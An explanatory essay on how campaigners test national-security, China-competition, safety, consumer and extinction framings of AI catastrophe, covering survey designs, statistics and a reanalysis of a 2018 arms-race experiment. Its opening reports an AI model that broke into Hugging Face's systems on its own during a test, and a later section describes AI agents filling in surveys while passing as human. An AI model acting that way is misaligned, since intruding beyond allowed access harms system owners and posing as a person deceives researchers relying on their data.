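# Message testing of national-security and other framings of AI catastrophe

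## The rival messages and what a message test measures

Message testing is the study of how people respond to differently worded messages on the same subject. Advertisers and political campaigns routinely do it before they spend money on a slogan. They use polls, ranking exercises, focus groups and randomised experiments, which assign messages to people at random. People who want governments to act against catastrophic risks from AI have adopted the same methods, mostly in the United States, because they disagree about how to make their case. Some would talk about national security, some about product safety or children, and some about human survival.

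An AI catastrophe is very large-scale harm from AI, up to human extinction. Misuse could cause one, for example if someone used an AI system to build a biological weapon or to shut down a country's hospitals and power stations.

AI catastrophe could also come about through loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. Nobody has seen this at catastrophic scale, but there has been a small example of an AI system acting out of bounds. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had, on its own, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. President Trump then said that his administration was weighing tighter controls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*).

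### Five messages for one policy

A campaigner could argue in at least five ways for a law that makes companies test their most powerful AI models for dangerous abilities before release. In the invented sentences below, the demand stays the same and only the reason changes.

| Message | Sample sentence |
|---|---|
| Security-threat | Congress should require testing of the most powerful AI models, because a model that helps terrorists build a bioweapon endangers the nation. |
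| China-competition | Congress should require testing of the most powerful AI models, because a disaster with an untested one would cost America its lead over China. |
| Public-safety | Congress should require testing of the most powerful AI models, because we already test aircraft and medicines before the public has to rely on them. |
| Consumer-protection | Congress should require testing of the most powerful AI models, because companies owe it to parents and workers to find the harms before they sell the product. |
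| Extinction | Congress should require testing of the most powerful AI models, because AI that escapes human control could wipe out humanity. |

The China-competition sentence is unusual because politicians and lobbyists nearly always argue the reverse, that Congress should *not* require testing because the delay would help China. The sentence still makes sense, and a few people argue along similar lines. In *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary on the White House's AI plans by analysts at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Janet Egan recalled that a couple of major accidents had undone decades of progress in nuclear energy, and warned that a large AI incident could likewise undermine American leadership. She was arguing for better preparation for incidents, which is a milder demand than mandatory testing.

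Some of the other message types also overlap. Loss of control can appear in a security-threat message, as a danger to the nation, or in an extinction message, as a danger to the whole species. Public-safety and consumer-protection messages both draw on the way governments treat ordinary products, but a public-safety message concerns everyone who could get hurt, including people who never use the product, while a consumer-protection message concerns what companies owe users, parents and workers.

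In real politics, people mix the messages. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, used public-safety language in July 2026 when he justified a bipartisan "kill switch" bill by the need to prevent "catastrophic harm". Yet the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), and the choice of that department also links it to security. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls the safety of the most advanced models "a national security and public safety issue" in its *Public policy agenda*.

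The consumer-protection message also often appears alongside other messages. OpenAI endorsed four California bills in September 2026, including one on children's use of companion chatbots and another on screening against biological threats, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. That month, Barack Obama advised Democrats to offer a plan for safety, a plan to keep children from being "corrupted", and concrete answers about lost jobs, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). If an audience liked a speech that combined these messages, nobody could tell which one they had responded to, so message testers test each one separately.

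### National security, argued both ways

"National security" covers two of the five messages, and they can support opposite policies. A security-threat message presents the AI itself as the danger, so the natural remedy is to control it. When the message is about competition with China, the danger is falling behind, which makes speed the natural remedy and makes rules look like a handicap for only one side.

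In March 2025, two leading American AI companies responded to a White House request for advice on a planned AI strategy. Their responses, sent a week apart, show the contrast.

Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, based much of its reply on the security threat. The company reported that its newest model had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development. It also reported that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download for free, had answered most of Anthropic's questions about making biological weapons, even when the wording was plainly malicious. The company concluded that if evidence shows that AI systems pose critical national-security risks, the government should require developers, including Anthropic, to test for them. Because officials could not yet gather that evidence well, Anthropic asked them to preserve the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce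 Department body working with companies on such tests.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, wrote the company's reply. Lehane (2025) listed the AI laws that American states were trying to pass among China's strategic advantages. He argued that states can enforce their rules more easily on American companies than on Chinese ones, so the laws would burden only the American side and could "undermine our national security". He counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year. He proposed replacing them with a voluntary partnership with the federal government, whose members would be protected from state rules on the security of the most advanced models. Lehane acknowledged that such models worsen the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons, but he didn't think these risks called for a legal duty.

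He was right about the asymmetry, since no American legislature can bind a laboratory in China. TIME had already described the argument in 2024 as a common one among technology executives and lobbyists.

Both messages then appeared in the strategy itself. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, opens by stating that America is in a race for global dominance in AI, and argues from there for removing "red tape" and steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules. The security threat comes much later, in passages that CNAS reproduced, which warn that the most powerful systems may soon create new risks of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. To address these risks, the plan recommends that government experts evaluate models "in partnership with" their developers. It is firmer with biology laboratories. Those that take federal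 research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and the rule would be enforced. The security-threat message therefore did lead to a mandatory control, but it applied to laboratories rather than AI companies.

By December the race had become grounds for legal action against the states. In the White House's executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump wrote that American AI companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win against "adversaries". He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also ordered a proposal for a federal law to override them, except for those that protect children. The exception suggests that even a president committed to the race saw little to gain from using that argument against a popular consumer-protection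 cause.

The law professor Gilad Abiri has taken the China-competition argument apart to see what it needs in order to work. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, finds three assumptions in it:

- that a lead in AI lasts once a country has won it;
- that rules slow developers down a good deal;
- that a faster but less supervised industry leaves the country safer on balance.

He rejects all three. On the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", drew the opposite lesson. He put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Whether a thin lead is a good reason to give up safety for speed depends on whether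 you think the lead can be held.

Abiri also puts Anthropic among the companies that use rivalry with China to win relief from regulation, which is only partly fair. He quotes its request to "eliminate regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment", but the full sentence in Anthropic's submission specifies federal agencies and concerns the government's own use of AI. Anthropic did want to widen America's lead, chiefly through tighter limits on the export of advanced chips. So a speaker can hold both messages at once and use the rivalry with China to argue for a control, provided that the control restricts China.

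OpenAI has since changed its position. In September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), a post by the same executive who had asked for a voluntary partnership eighteen months earlier. The company wanted to require developers to show, before deploying a model, that it passes tests of alignment, meaning whether it acts as people intend. Stanciuc (2026) lists the proposed requirements in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* and remarks that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. OpenAI also backed global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities" (quoted in IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*), which is sharply at odds with the China-competition message.

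The White House stayed closer to it. Trump told reporters that month that "whoever wins AI wins", and Gold (2026) judged in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that few people besides him and his allies wanted speed without ground rules. In October he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

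The finding that "the national-security message tested well" is therefore almost uninformative without the message's wording, especially what it presents as the danger to the country. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, combined two dangers in one remark to reporters. According to AsiaOne, he said that AI needs some guardrails so that it "doesn't run away", and then that losing America's edge over China "would be a national security threat". He used the phrase "national security" only in the second argument, which is about speed. A pollster who tested the whole remark as a security message would be measuring an argument for guardrails and an argument for speed, which partly cancel each other.

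### What counts as framing

Framing means presenting an issue or policy through one consideration rather than another. In the strictest version, which political scientists call equivalence framing, only the wording changes and the facts stay the same. For example, "the model passed 95 of 100 safety tests" and "the model failed 5 of 100 safety tests" give the same information, so anyone who reacts differently to them is reacting to the wording alone.

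The five messages almost always differ through emphasis framing, in which each speaker picks out a different consideration and leaves the rest unsaid. The security-threat sentence includes the claim that AI could help terrorists build a weapon, which the consumer-protection sentence leaves out. If people who read the security sentence end up more supportive of testing, national security may matter more to them. Or they may never have heard that AI could do such a thing, and any source of the news would have moved them as much. "Bioweapon" may also be a more vivid word than "harms", in which case a duller security sentence might lose.

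The comparison is still useful to a campaigner who has to choose between two leaflets and may not care why one works better. But a result about two particular sentences is weaker evidence about the considerations behind them, and drawing conclusions about those considerations requires testing several versions of each message.

Messages can differ in the policy position they argue for as well as in emphasis. If one group reads a security-threat case for AI testing and another reads a China-competition case against it, the two groups will probably differ afterwards in how much they support testing. That difference measures ordinary persuasion, the effect of arguing for a policy rather than against it.

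### Four outcomes that can come apart

The other thing to settle is what "works" means. A test can measure at least four outcomes, and each needs its own question.

- **Concern** is how worried people are: "How worried are you that AI could cause a catastrophe?"
- **Support** is which side they take on a policy: "Do you favour or oppose a law requiring companies to test their most powerful models?"
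- **Salience** is how high the issue ranks among the things they care about: "Which issues will matter most to your vote?"
- **Willingness to act** is whether they would sign a petition, give money or call their representative. Testers can ask about this, or better, provide a petition link and count who uses it.

A message about China is the most obvious case in which concern could rise while support falls. A reader who learns that China is about to overtake America may become more worried about AI and national security, and for that reason less willing to accept a testing law. A survey that asked only about concern would make the message look like a success for people who want controls, even though it had reduced support for a testing law. An extinction message could fail differently, by frightening people without persuading them that such a law would be enough to address the danger. And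 if nine people in ten already favour a policy, no message can raise support by more than ten percentage points, though it might still make those nine care more.

Salience is a separate matter because people hold many opinions that never affect their vote. Someone can favour mandatory testing whenever a pollster asks but rarely think about it otherwise. Even a rise in the salience of AI may have little to do with catastrophe. AsiaOne reported that AI had become a major issue in the 2026 midterm elections, but the complaints it described were about data centres: lost farmland, water supplies and electricity bills. A candidate who responded to voters' rising concern about AI with a speech about loss of control might be addressing a risk that few of those voters had in mind.

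Getting people to act is harder than changing their opinions because acting takes effort, and averages can hide which messages prompt action. Suppose one message makes everybody slightly more favourable to AI testing but prompts nobody to call Congress, while another has no effect on 98 readers in 100 and prompts the other two to call. The first message would produce higher average support. A group that wants people to call Congress should choose the second, but a campaign for a state ballot measure would do better with the first, because every voter has to pick a side anyway.

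## Designing a test in which only the framing differs

Once a campaign knows which outcome it cares about, someone has to turn that outcome into a survey question. For messages about AI, one question is seldom enough, because a message about China could make people favour both safety testing and faster development. Two invented questions would catch both movements:

- Do you favour or oppose a law requiring companies to test their most powerful AI models for dangerous abilities before release, even if testing delays new models?
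- Do you favour or oppose the United States building more powerful AI as fast as it can, even if that leaves less time for safety testing?

Both questions include a drawback to keep initial support low enough for a message to raise it. The next step is to choose among the six kinds of test in common use.

### Polls and focus groups

The cheapest test is a single poll question, such as the first of the two above. It measures how many people favour the law on the day they answer. It can't show what persuaded them, because everyone read the same words. Pollsters sometimes try to get round this by asking, "Would the risk of bioweapons make you more likely to support the law?" But people are poor judges of what would change their minds, and someone who already supports the law will probably say yes just to express that support.

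In a poll with arguments for and against, everybody reads a case from each side before choosing one. This is closer to a real campaign, where opponents answer back, but the result depends on how well the pollster argues each side. Suppose 62% choose testing when the opposing argument is about red tape. The figure might drop to 50% if the opposing argument were about losing to China, and neither number is the "true" level of support. Asking the same people before and after they read the arguments helps a little, although some will stick to their first answer to look consistent and others will give the answer they think the pollster wants.

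A dial test is a focus group in which a few dozen people watch a speech and each turn a dial up or down as they like or dislike what they hear. The tester plots the average reaction against the script. If the line drops at the word "extinction", the speechwriter knows which sentence to look at and can ask the group about it afterwards. But the readings also reflect reactions to the speaker's voice and to whatever came just before, and a few dozen people are too few to represent the public. People can also like a sentence without changing their minds about a law.

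Small groups are most useful for drafting messages. For the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a study of how to talk about bias in AI, researchers held 100 one-to-one interviews and six discussion groups of six people each. They used the groups to refine messages that had done well in a first survey experiment, then ran further tests on thousands of people.

### MaxDiff

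MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling) is a way to rank a long list of messages by showing people a few at a time and asking them to pick the most and least compelling. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) used it on 18 messages about AI risks. In that study, 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions each, and every question showed 4 messages chosen at random.

The simplest way to score a message is by counting:

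score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown

In that study, 1,063 people each answered 15 questions, and each question showed four messages. That gives 63,780 showings, or about 3,543 for each of the 18 messages. If people picked one message as best 1,200 times and as worst 700 times (invented numbers), its score would be (1,200 − 700) / 3,543, or about 0.14. Scores run from −1, for a message always picked as worst, to +1, for one always picked as best. If everyone chose at random, each message would be picked as best and as worst about 886 times each, and would score close to zero.

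With this many showings, chance could shift a score by about 0.02 in either direction. The real margin is wider, perhaps up to 0.04, because each person judged the same message three or four times and those judgments aren't independent. Two messages that score 0.14 and 0.13 are therefore effectively tied.

MaxDiff ranks messages against each other but does not show whether any of them changes people's minds. Every question has exactly one best and one worst answer, so the scores balance out around zero however strong the messages are. If none of the 18 messages persuaded anyone, one would still rank first, and a strong message would score poorly against even stronger ones. The test also has no control group that reads no message, and it does not measure support for any policy.

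Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They concluded that messages about jobs and children had the most potential. That may be right, but their respondents were judging messages, and the study did not count petition signatures. MaxDiff is a good way to cut 18 candidate messages to five for a more expensive test.

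### Conjoint experiments

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between packages whose features vary at random, and the tester works out how much each feature affected their choices. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed pairs of proposals for regulating AI to 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Each person chose one proposal from each of nine pairs.

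The main result of such an experiment is the marginal mean, the share of times that people chose a proposal with a given feature, averaged over its other features. Across the seven countries, the marginal mean for safety was 12 percentage points higher than the one for innovation. This gap slightly understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. The gap implies that when one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, people chose safety about 60% of the time.

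The design works well for separating the effects of features that usually appear together. A tester could vary the speaker, the danger and the policy in one study and see which mattered most. But a choice between two packages only ranks them, so it can show that people prefer a safety proposal to an innovation proposal without showing that any argument increased their support for safety.

Conjoint results also reflect habits unrelated to the subject, such as favoring whichever option comes first. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents chose the first proposal in a pair 55.8% of the time. This did not bias the estimates, because random assignment put every feature first about equally often. A tester who always listed the security message first would give it an advantage.

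### Randomised message experiments

Only a randomised message experiment directly measures whether a message changes what people think. The tester randomly assigns each person to read one message or none, then asks everyone the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, party and everything else, so any sizeable difference in their answers is caused by the message.

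The FrameWorks Institute ran three experiments of this kind, with 7,867 American adults in total. Participants had to keep their message on the screen for at least 30 seconds, while a control group went straight to the questions. The researchers randomized the order of the questions so that no topic always benefited from fresh attention. They removed people who finished in less than a third of the median time, gave the same rating to every item, or typed nonsense.

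Anyone who copies the first of those rules should calculate the median completion time separately for each group, because a control group has less to read and finishes sooner. Dropouts can also make the comparison unfair. If a frightening message makes nervous people close the survey, the ones who stay are calmer than the control group. The tester should report how many people left each group.

A randomised experiment still measures only what people answer a minute after reading a text that they had to read and that no opponent replied to.

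### Five messages that differ in one thing

An experiment to compare the five AI messages would have six groups, one for each message and one that reads nothing. Every message would introduce the same speaker, "An engineer who tests AI systems for a living writes:", and end by recommending the same policy, "Testing the most powerful models before release would help us find such dangers in time." Only the text in between would differ, and it is 27 words long in each of the invented examples below.

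| Message | The part that changes |
|---|---|
| Security-threat | An untested AI model could help terrorists make a biological weapon or break into our power stations. That would put the security of the nation at risk. |
| China-competition | An untested AI model could cause a disaster that turns Americans against the technology and halts our progress. That would put our lead over China at risk. |
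| Public-safety | An untested AI model could cause many deadly accidents, just as untested aircraft and untested medicines once did. That would put the safety of everyone at risk. |
| Consumer-protection | An untested AI model could manipulate children or cheat customers while the company selling it keeps the profits. That would put the families using it at risk. |
| Extinction | An untested AI model could escape human control and go on acting against us until nobody is left. That would put the survival of humanity at risk. |

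All six groups would then answer the two questions in random order, one about the testing law and one about building AI as fast as possible. Suppose the China-competition message raised support for the law by 3 points and support for building AI as fast as possible by 8. A campaigner for testing would probably not use that message, even though it raised support for the law.

The usual China-competition message argues against testing. A tester who also wants to know how much damage that message does can add a seventh group, but should leave its result out of the ranking of the other five.

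Now suppose the tester had been careless and had written these two messages:

- A retired general warns that terrorists could use AI to spread smallpox through an airport, and urges Congress to require safety tests.
- A consumer group says that AI products may cause problems for some users.

If the first message beat the second by ten points, the national-security framing might be the reason, but so might any of three other differences. People may trust generals more than consumer groups. The smallpox in the airport is far more vivid than "problems". And only the first message mentions testing, so its readers already know which answer the speaker wants when they reach the question about a testing law. A larger sample would not show which of the four differences produced the ten points.

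Keeping the speaker and the policy the same removes two of these faults. The speaker can still favor one framing over another, since people may believe an engineer about accidents but dismiss the same engineer on China. A tester with enough money can have two different speakers deliver each message and check whether the ranking stays the same.

Vividness is harder to control. Researchers can ask a separate group to rate each text for clarity, believability and vividness, then rewrite the texts until the ratings are close. Some differences will remain because extinction is worse than being cheated by a company, and a text written to hide this would no longer test the extinction framing.

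To avoid mistaking the effect of new facts for the effect of framing, survey researchers aim for information equivalence, which means that the texts change readers' beliefs only about the feature under test. Lundgren and Tallberg tried to approximate this by giving everyone the same balanced introduction to AI's benefits and risks, and by putting "safety" and "innovation" in phrases of similar length and tone. The six groups in the model experiment could read a similar introduction first, though each message would then be a little less new to them.

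Finally, the model experiment should have at least three versions of each message, with each participant reading one. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote three for each theme. One of their three on mental health, a line from someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt reality, did so badly that it pulled down the average for the whole theme. A tester who had written only that version would have wrongly concluded that mental health was a weak theme.

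### Opt-in panels and probability panels

Survey respondents come from either an opt-in panel or a probability panel. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, often recruited through online advertising, who receive small rewards for each survey. For a probability panel, the polling organisation selects households at random and recruits them, so nobody can volunteer.

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, uses a probability panel, which recruits randomly selected households by post, email, telephone and visits to the door. In July 2026 it interviewed 1,165 people for one survey. After refusals at both the recruitment and survey stages, the cumulative response rate was 7.4%. Weighting, which counts some people more heavily to make the sample match the population, increases the margin of error. The survey's margin was 3.7 points, the same as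 for a simple random sample of about 700 people.

Splitting those 1,165 people into six groups would leave fewer than 200 per message, too few to detect most effects. Probability panels are expensive, so most message testers use volunteers. The studies by the FrameWorks Institute, Lundgren and Tallberg, and Trippenbach and colleagues all did, with quotas to make their samples resemble the population on traits such as age and sex. Dimock (2026) notes in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that the cost of high-quality polling has risen quickly while cheap opt-in polls have multiplied.

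Using a panel of volunteers is easier to defend for an experiment than for a poll. If a poll finds 70% support for a testing law, that figure is reliable only if the sample represents the public. An experiment compares two groups from the same panel, so if volunteers favor testing more than other people do, support is overstated by about the same amount in both groups and the difference between them changes little. That difference would be misleading if volunteers also reacted differently to the messages, for instance because they already knew more about AI.

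### People who don't read the message

Bogus respondents are a worse problem for opt-in panels than enthusiastic ones. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, examined a Pew Research Center survey that asked 11,114 volunteers trap questions, where the honest answer was almost certainly no. Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used Fizzypress, a social network that Pew had made up. Eighteen percent failed at least one of four trap questions.

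Such people distort polls in predictable ways, because they tend to say yes to everything and pick answers near the top of the list. When the Pew Research Center reversed the order of two answers about undocumented immigrants, the result moved by 9 points, and the average shift across 13 questions was 7. A message tester should shuffle the answers too. The tendency to say yes is another reason to ask about both safety rules and racing ahead, since a person who strongly favours both may not be reading the questions.

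In an experiment, people who ignore the message mostly shrink its measured effect. If a message moves attentive readers by 10 points but 18% of each group answer as they would have anyway, the measured effect is 8.2 points. The shrinkage may differ by party. In Pew's survey, people who gave nonsensical or other problematic written answers said they had voted for Trump over Harris by 29 points. If fake respondents are over-represented among self-described Trump voters, those voters will look harder to persuade than they are.

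Trap questions removed much of the bad data. Matching respondents to the voter register, which some campaign pollsters prefer, made several problems worse because it excluded many honest people who didn't want to give their names and addresses.

Carelessness is also common among people who aren't cheating. Lundgren and Tallberg included a question that appeared to be about news sources but told people to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok", and 43.5% of the Americans failed it. They asked it before the experiment and kept everybody in the main analysis. When they analyzed the attentive people separately, they found slightly stronger preferences. It is right to put the check first, because screening people *after* they have read the messages risks removing different kinds of people from each group.

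### Are the respondents human?

By 2025, AI agents could complete surveys and pass as people. Two studies from 2026 give different estimates of how many do.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,200 respondents recruited through ten platforms. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 11% to 16% appeared to be automated. On the other platforms, 1% or less did, and differences in the quality of human answers mattered several times more than automation. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Chen, Urminsky and colleagues, 2026) found that 6% to 41% of participants failed its tests for AI, depending on the platform.

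Neither result is conclusive. Prolific, a company that sells access to survey respondents, funded the first study and built its detection tool. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that AI could infiltrate surveys, objected that outsiders can't check the tool, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The second study's tests wrongly flagged only 2.4% of people who took them in person. But people in a room with a researcher probably pay more attention than volunteers at home, so some who failed online may have been careless humans.

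People can also ask a chatbot for help with part of a survey. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with the studies they had completed. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study, it had helped with only 1% of 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The researchers couldn't see histories from other chatbots, which many of the workers also used, so the true share may be higher. If it is still close to 1%, chatbot help would hardly change the result of a message experiment, whereas inattention on the scale that Pew found could.

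That may not last. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) showed in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* that agents running on a person's own computer can now fill in a survey for the cost of the electricity. Written answers identified the agents better than anything else the team measured, so a message test should include at least one open question. It should also ask people directly whether they used AI, which Xu and Malkin (2026) found in *A Penny for Your Prompts* to be surprisingly effective for something that costs almost nothing.

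Some firms use AI models to imitate survey respondents instead of surveying people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) found that this method estimates public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. It is therefore unsuitable for testing which messages appeal to which party.

### Working out the effect

The treatment effect is the average answer in the group that read the message minus the average in the control group. For a yes-or-no question, the averages are simply the shares who said yes. If p₁ is the share among the n₁ people who read the message, and p₀ the share among the n₀ people in the control group, then:

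effect = p₁ − p₀

standard error = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ]

The standard error measures how much the estimated effect would typically vary by chance if the tester repeated the experiment with new people. The range from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it is a 95% interval, which would contain the true effect in about 95 of 100 such experiments.

If each group has 500 people, and support for the testing law is 60% among those who read the security-threat message and 54% in the control group, the effect is 6 points. The standard error is √(0.24/500 + 0.2484/500), which is about 0.031, or 3.1 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about −0.1 to 12.1 points.

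The data fit a message that does nothing and one that moves one reader in eight equally well, so it would be wrong to report either that the message added 6 points or that it failed because the interval includes zero. With 500 people per group and a true effect of 6 points, the interval would exclude zero only about half the time. Raising that to 80% would require about 1,060 people per group, or nearly 6,400 across all six groups.

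The tester can make the estimate more precise without enlarging the sample by asking people for their general views on AI before they read anything, then using regression to subtract the part of their later answers that those views predict. If the earlier answers account for half of the variation in the later ones, this improves precision as much as doubling the sample would. The questions should be general enough not to reveal the study's purpose.

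Comparing two messages takes far more people than comparing one message with no message. Suppose the security-threat message scores 6.5 points above the control group and the public-safety message 5.5, again with 500 people in each group. The difference between the two messages is one point, give or take six, so the test can't show that security worked and public safety didn't, even though the first message's interval just excludes zero and the second's just includes it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real two-point difference between messages, the tester would need more than 9,000 people in each group. Most published rankings of messages come from much smaller samples, so the order of the messages in the middle is largely due to luck.

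Each added message or question makes a false positive more likely. Five messages and two questions give ten comparisons, and if no message had any effect, the chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual 5% threshold could be as high as 40%. The FrameWorks Institute also looked at results that passed only a 10% threshold, as part of the broader pattern, though it says it doesn't usually base recommendations on them.

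The usual protection is to write down the main comparisons before collecting data, and to use a stricter significance threshold when there are many. Lundgren and Tallberg publicly registered eight hypotheses in advance and marked three further analyses as exploratory. A campaign that keeps its results private can record its planned comparisons in a dated memo, so that it can't later convince itself that it had always meant to test the winning message.

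## Testing national-security and China-competition messages

Very few experiments have randomly assigned people to read a national-security or China-competition message about AI. The oldest is also the closest to a campaigner's question. Zhang and Dafoe (2019, *Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 2,000 American adults through the polling company YouGov in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT came out, and publicly registered their analysis in advance. Part of the survey tested whether a short news article could change people's minds about an AI arms race between the United States and China.

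### Three articles about an arms race

Everybody first read the same prompt. According to leading analysts, it ran, an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which both countries were investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command. A control group of 510 people read nothing else. Everyone else also read one of three articles, whose full texts are in the report's *Appendix B*:

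- **The nationalist article** (505 people) reported that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a senior National Security Council official, who compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and thought China was on a path to getting there first.
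- **The war-risks article** (493 people) warned that the two countries might rush out military AI that they could not fully understand or control, and that this could cause catastrophic accidents, such as a rapid, automated escalation involving nuclear weapons. It then quoted Elon Musk, who called competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
- **The common-humanity article** (492 people) gave the same warning word for word, but followed it with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had died that March. He said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilization, and also that researchers could create AI "for the good of the world" if they managed it properly.

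People then rated their agreement with two statements, in random order, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some American advantages.

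Zhang and Dafoe plotted the effects without printing the numbers, but the published answers are detailed enough to recalculate the averages. The table below uses their weighted percentages and, following *Appendix A*, assigns the overall average to people who answered "I don't know".

| What people read | Invest more in military AI | Cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.61 | 0.55 |
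| Nationalist article | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| War-risks article (Musk) | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Common-humanity article (Hawking) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The only effect Zhang and Dafoe could distinguish from chance was that the Musk article lowered support for military investment. They put the drop at 27%, which appears to be the relative fall in the average, from 0.61 to 0.45. That percentage depends on where the scale starts. If they had numbered the same five answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, a drop of 5%.

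The underlying answers show the size of the effect more clearly. Among people who read only the prompt, 49% agreed with investing more and 14% disagreed. Among those who read the Musk article, 46% agreed and 20% disagreed. So the article mostly weakened strong agreement and created some opponents, while overall support fell only three points. The wording in the report's summary, that the article "slightly decreases" support, is a fairer description than 27%.

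A fall of 0.17 points is about 0.15 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). An effect of that size is about normal for a short text. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran a much larger experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some of them read an invented politician's statement that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions. Reading it raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, or about 0.14 standard deviations. The experiment had no security message, but it suggests how large an effect a tester can reasonably hope for from three paragraphs of text.

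The Musk result is also less certain than it looks. Ignoring the weights, the 95% interval for the fall runs from about 0.03 to 0.30 points. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons, and the effect would probably not be significant if Zhang and Dafoe had divided the 5% threshold by six. They made that kind of correction elsewhere in the survey, where they ran ten or thirteen tests at once. The experiment was also somewhat too small, since with about 500 people per group it would detect a true effect of 0.15 standard deviations only two times in three.

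### Why the China message did so little

The nationalist article argued for more military AI, yet its readers supported that slightly less than the control group did. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the data make it unlikely that the article raised support by more than about 0.06 points on the five-point scale, so this China-competition message failed, at least in this setting.

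The control group had also read a message about China. Everyone read a shared prompt saying that China was spending billions on AI weapons, and the statement about military investment included a reason for it, to make sure that the United States "doesn't fall behind China's" capabilities. People in the control group had therefore seen a short version of the nationalist argument before they answered, so the experiment measured what a longer version adds. It can't show how much the idea of a race with China affects people who weren't thinking about it. Testing that would require a control group that reads nothing about China and an outcome question that doesn't mention it.

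Many people also already thought China was strong in AI research, so a memo warning that China might win would not have surprised them much. In a separate part of the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked half of the sample to rate American AI research and the other half to rate Chinese AI research. Forty-six percent rated American research above average or the best in the world, and 53% rated Chinese research that highly.

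This doesn't mean the message would fail in 2026. When Zhang and Dafoe ran the survey, few people had used anything they would call a powerful AI system. They also measured support for military spending, rather than for the safety laws that lobbyists now try to stop by invoking China.

### Was it Musk, or what he said?

The articles with Musk and Hawking differed only in their last paragraphs. Support for military investment was 0.16 points lower after the Musk version than after the Hawking version, and a gap that large would be fairly unlikely by chance. So something in those paragraphs probably caused the difference, but it is impossible to tell what.

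The two messages may have had different effects because of who was speaking. Musk ran two well-known technology companies, and people may have thought he knew more about AI than Hawking, a physicist, or found a warning from a businessman more surprising. The danger described may also have mattered. Musk spoke of a world war caused by competition between countries, which is a direct objection to spending more on that competition, while Hawking spoke about AI in general. Hawking also ended on a hopeful note, which may have eased some of the alarm raised by his previous paragraph.

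The nationalist article has the same problem. Its speaker was an unnamed official in a leaked memo, so if the article had worked, nobody could have told whether the argument or the apparent secrecy was the reason.

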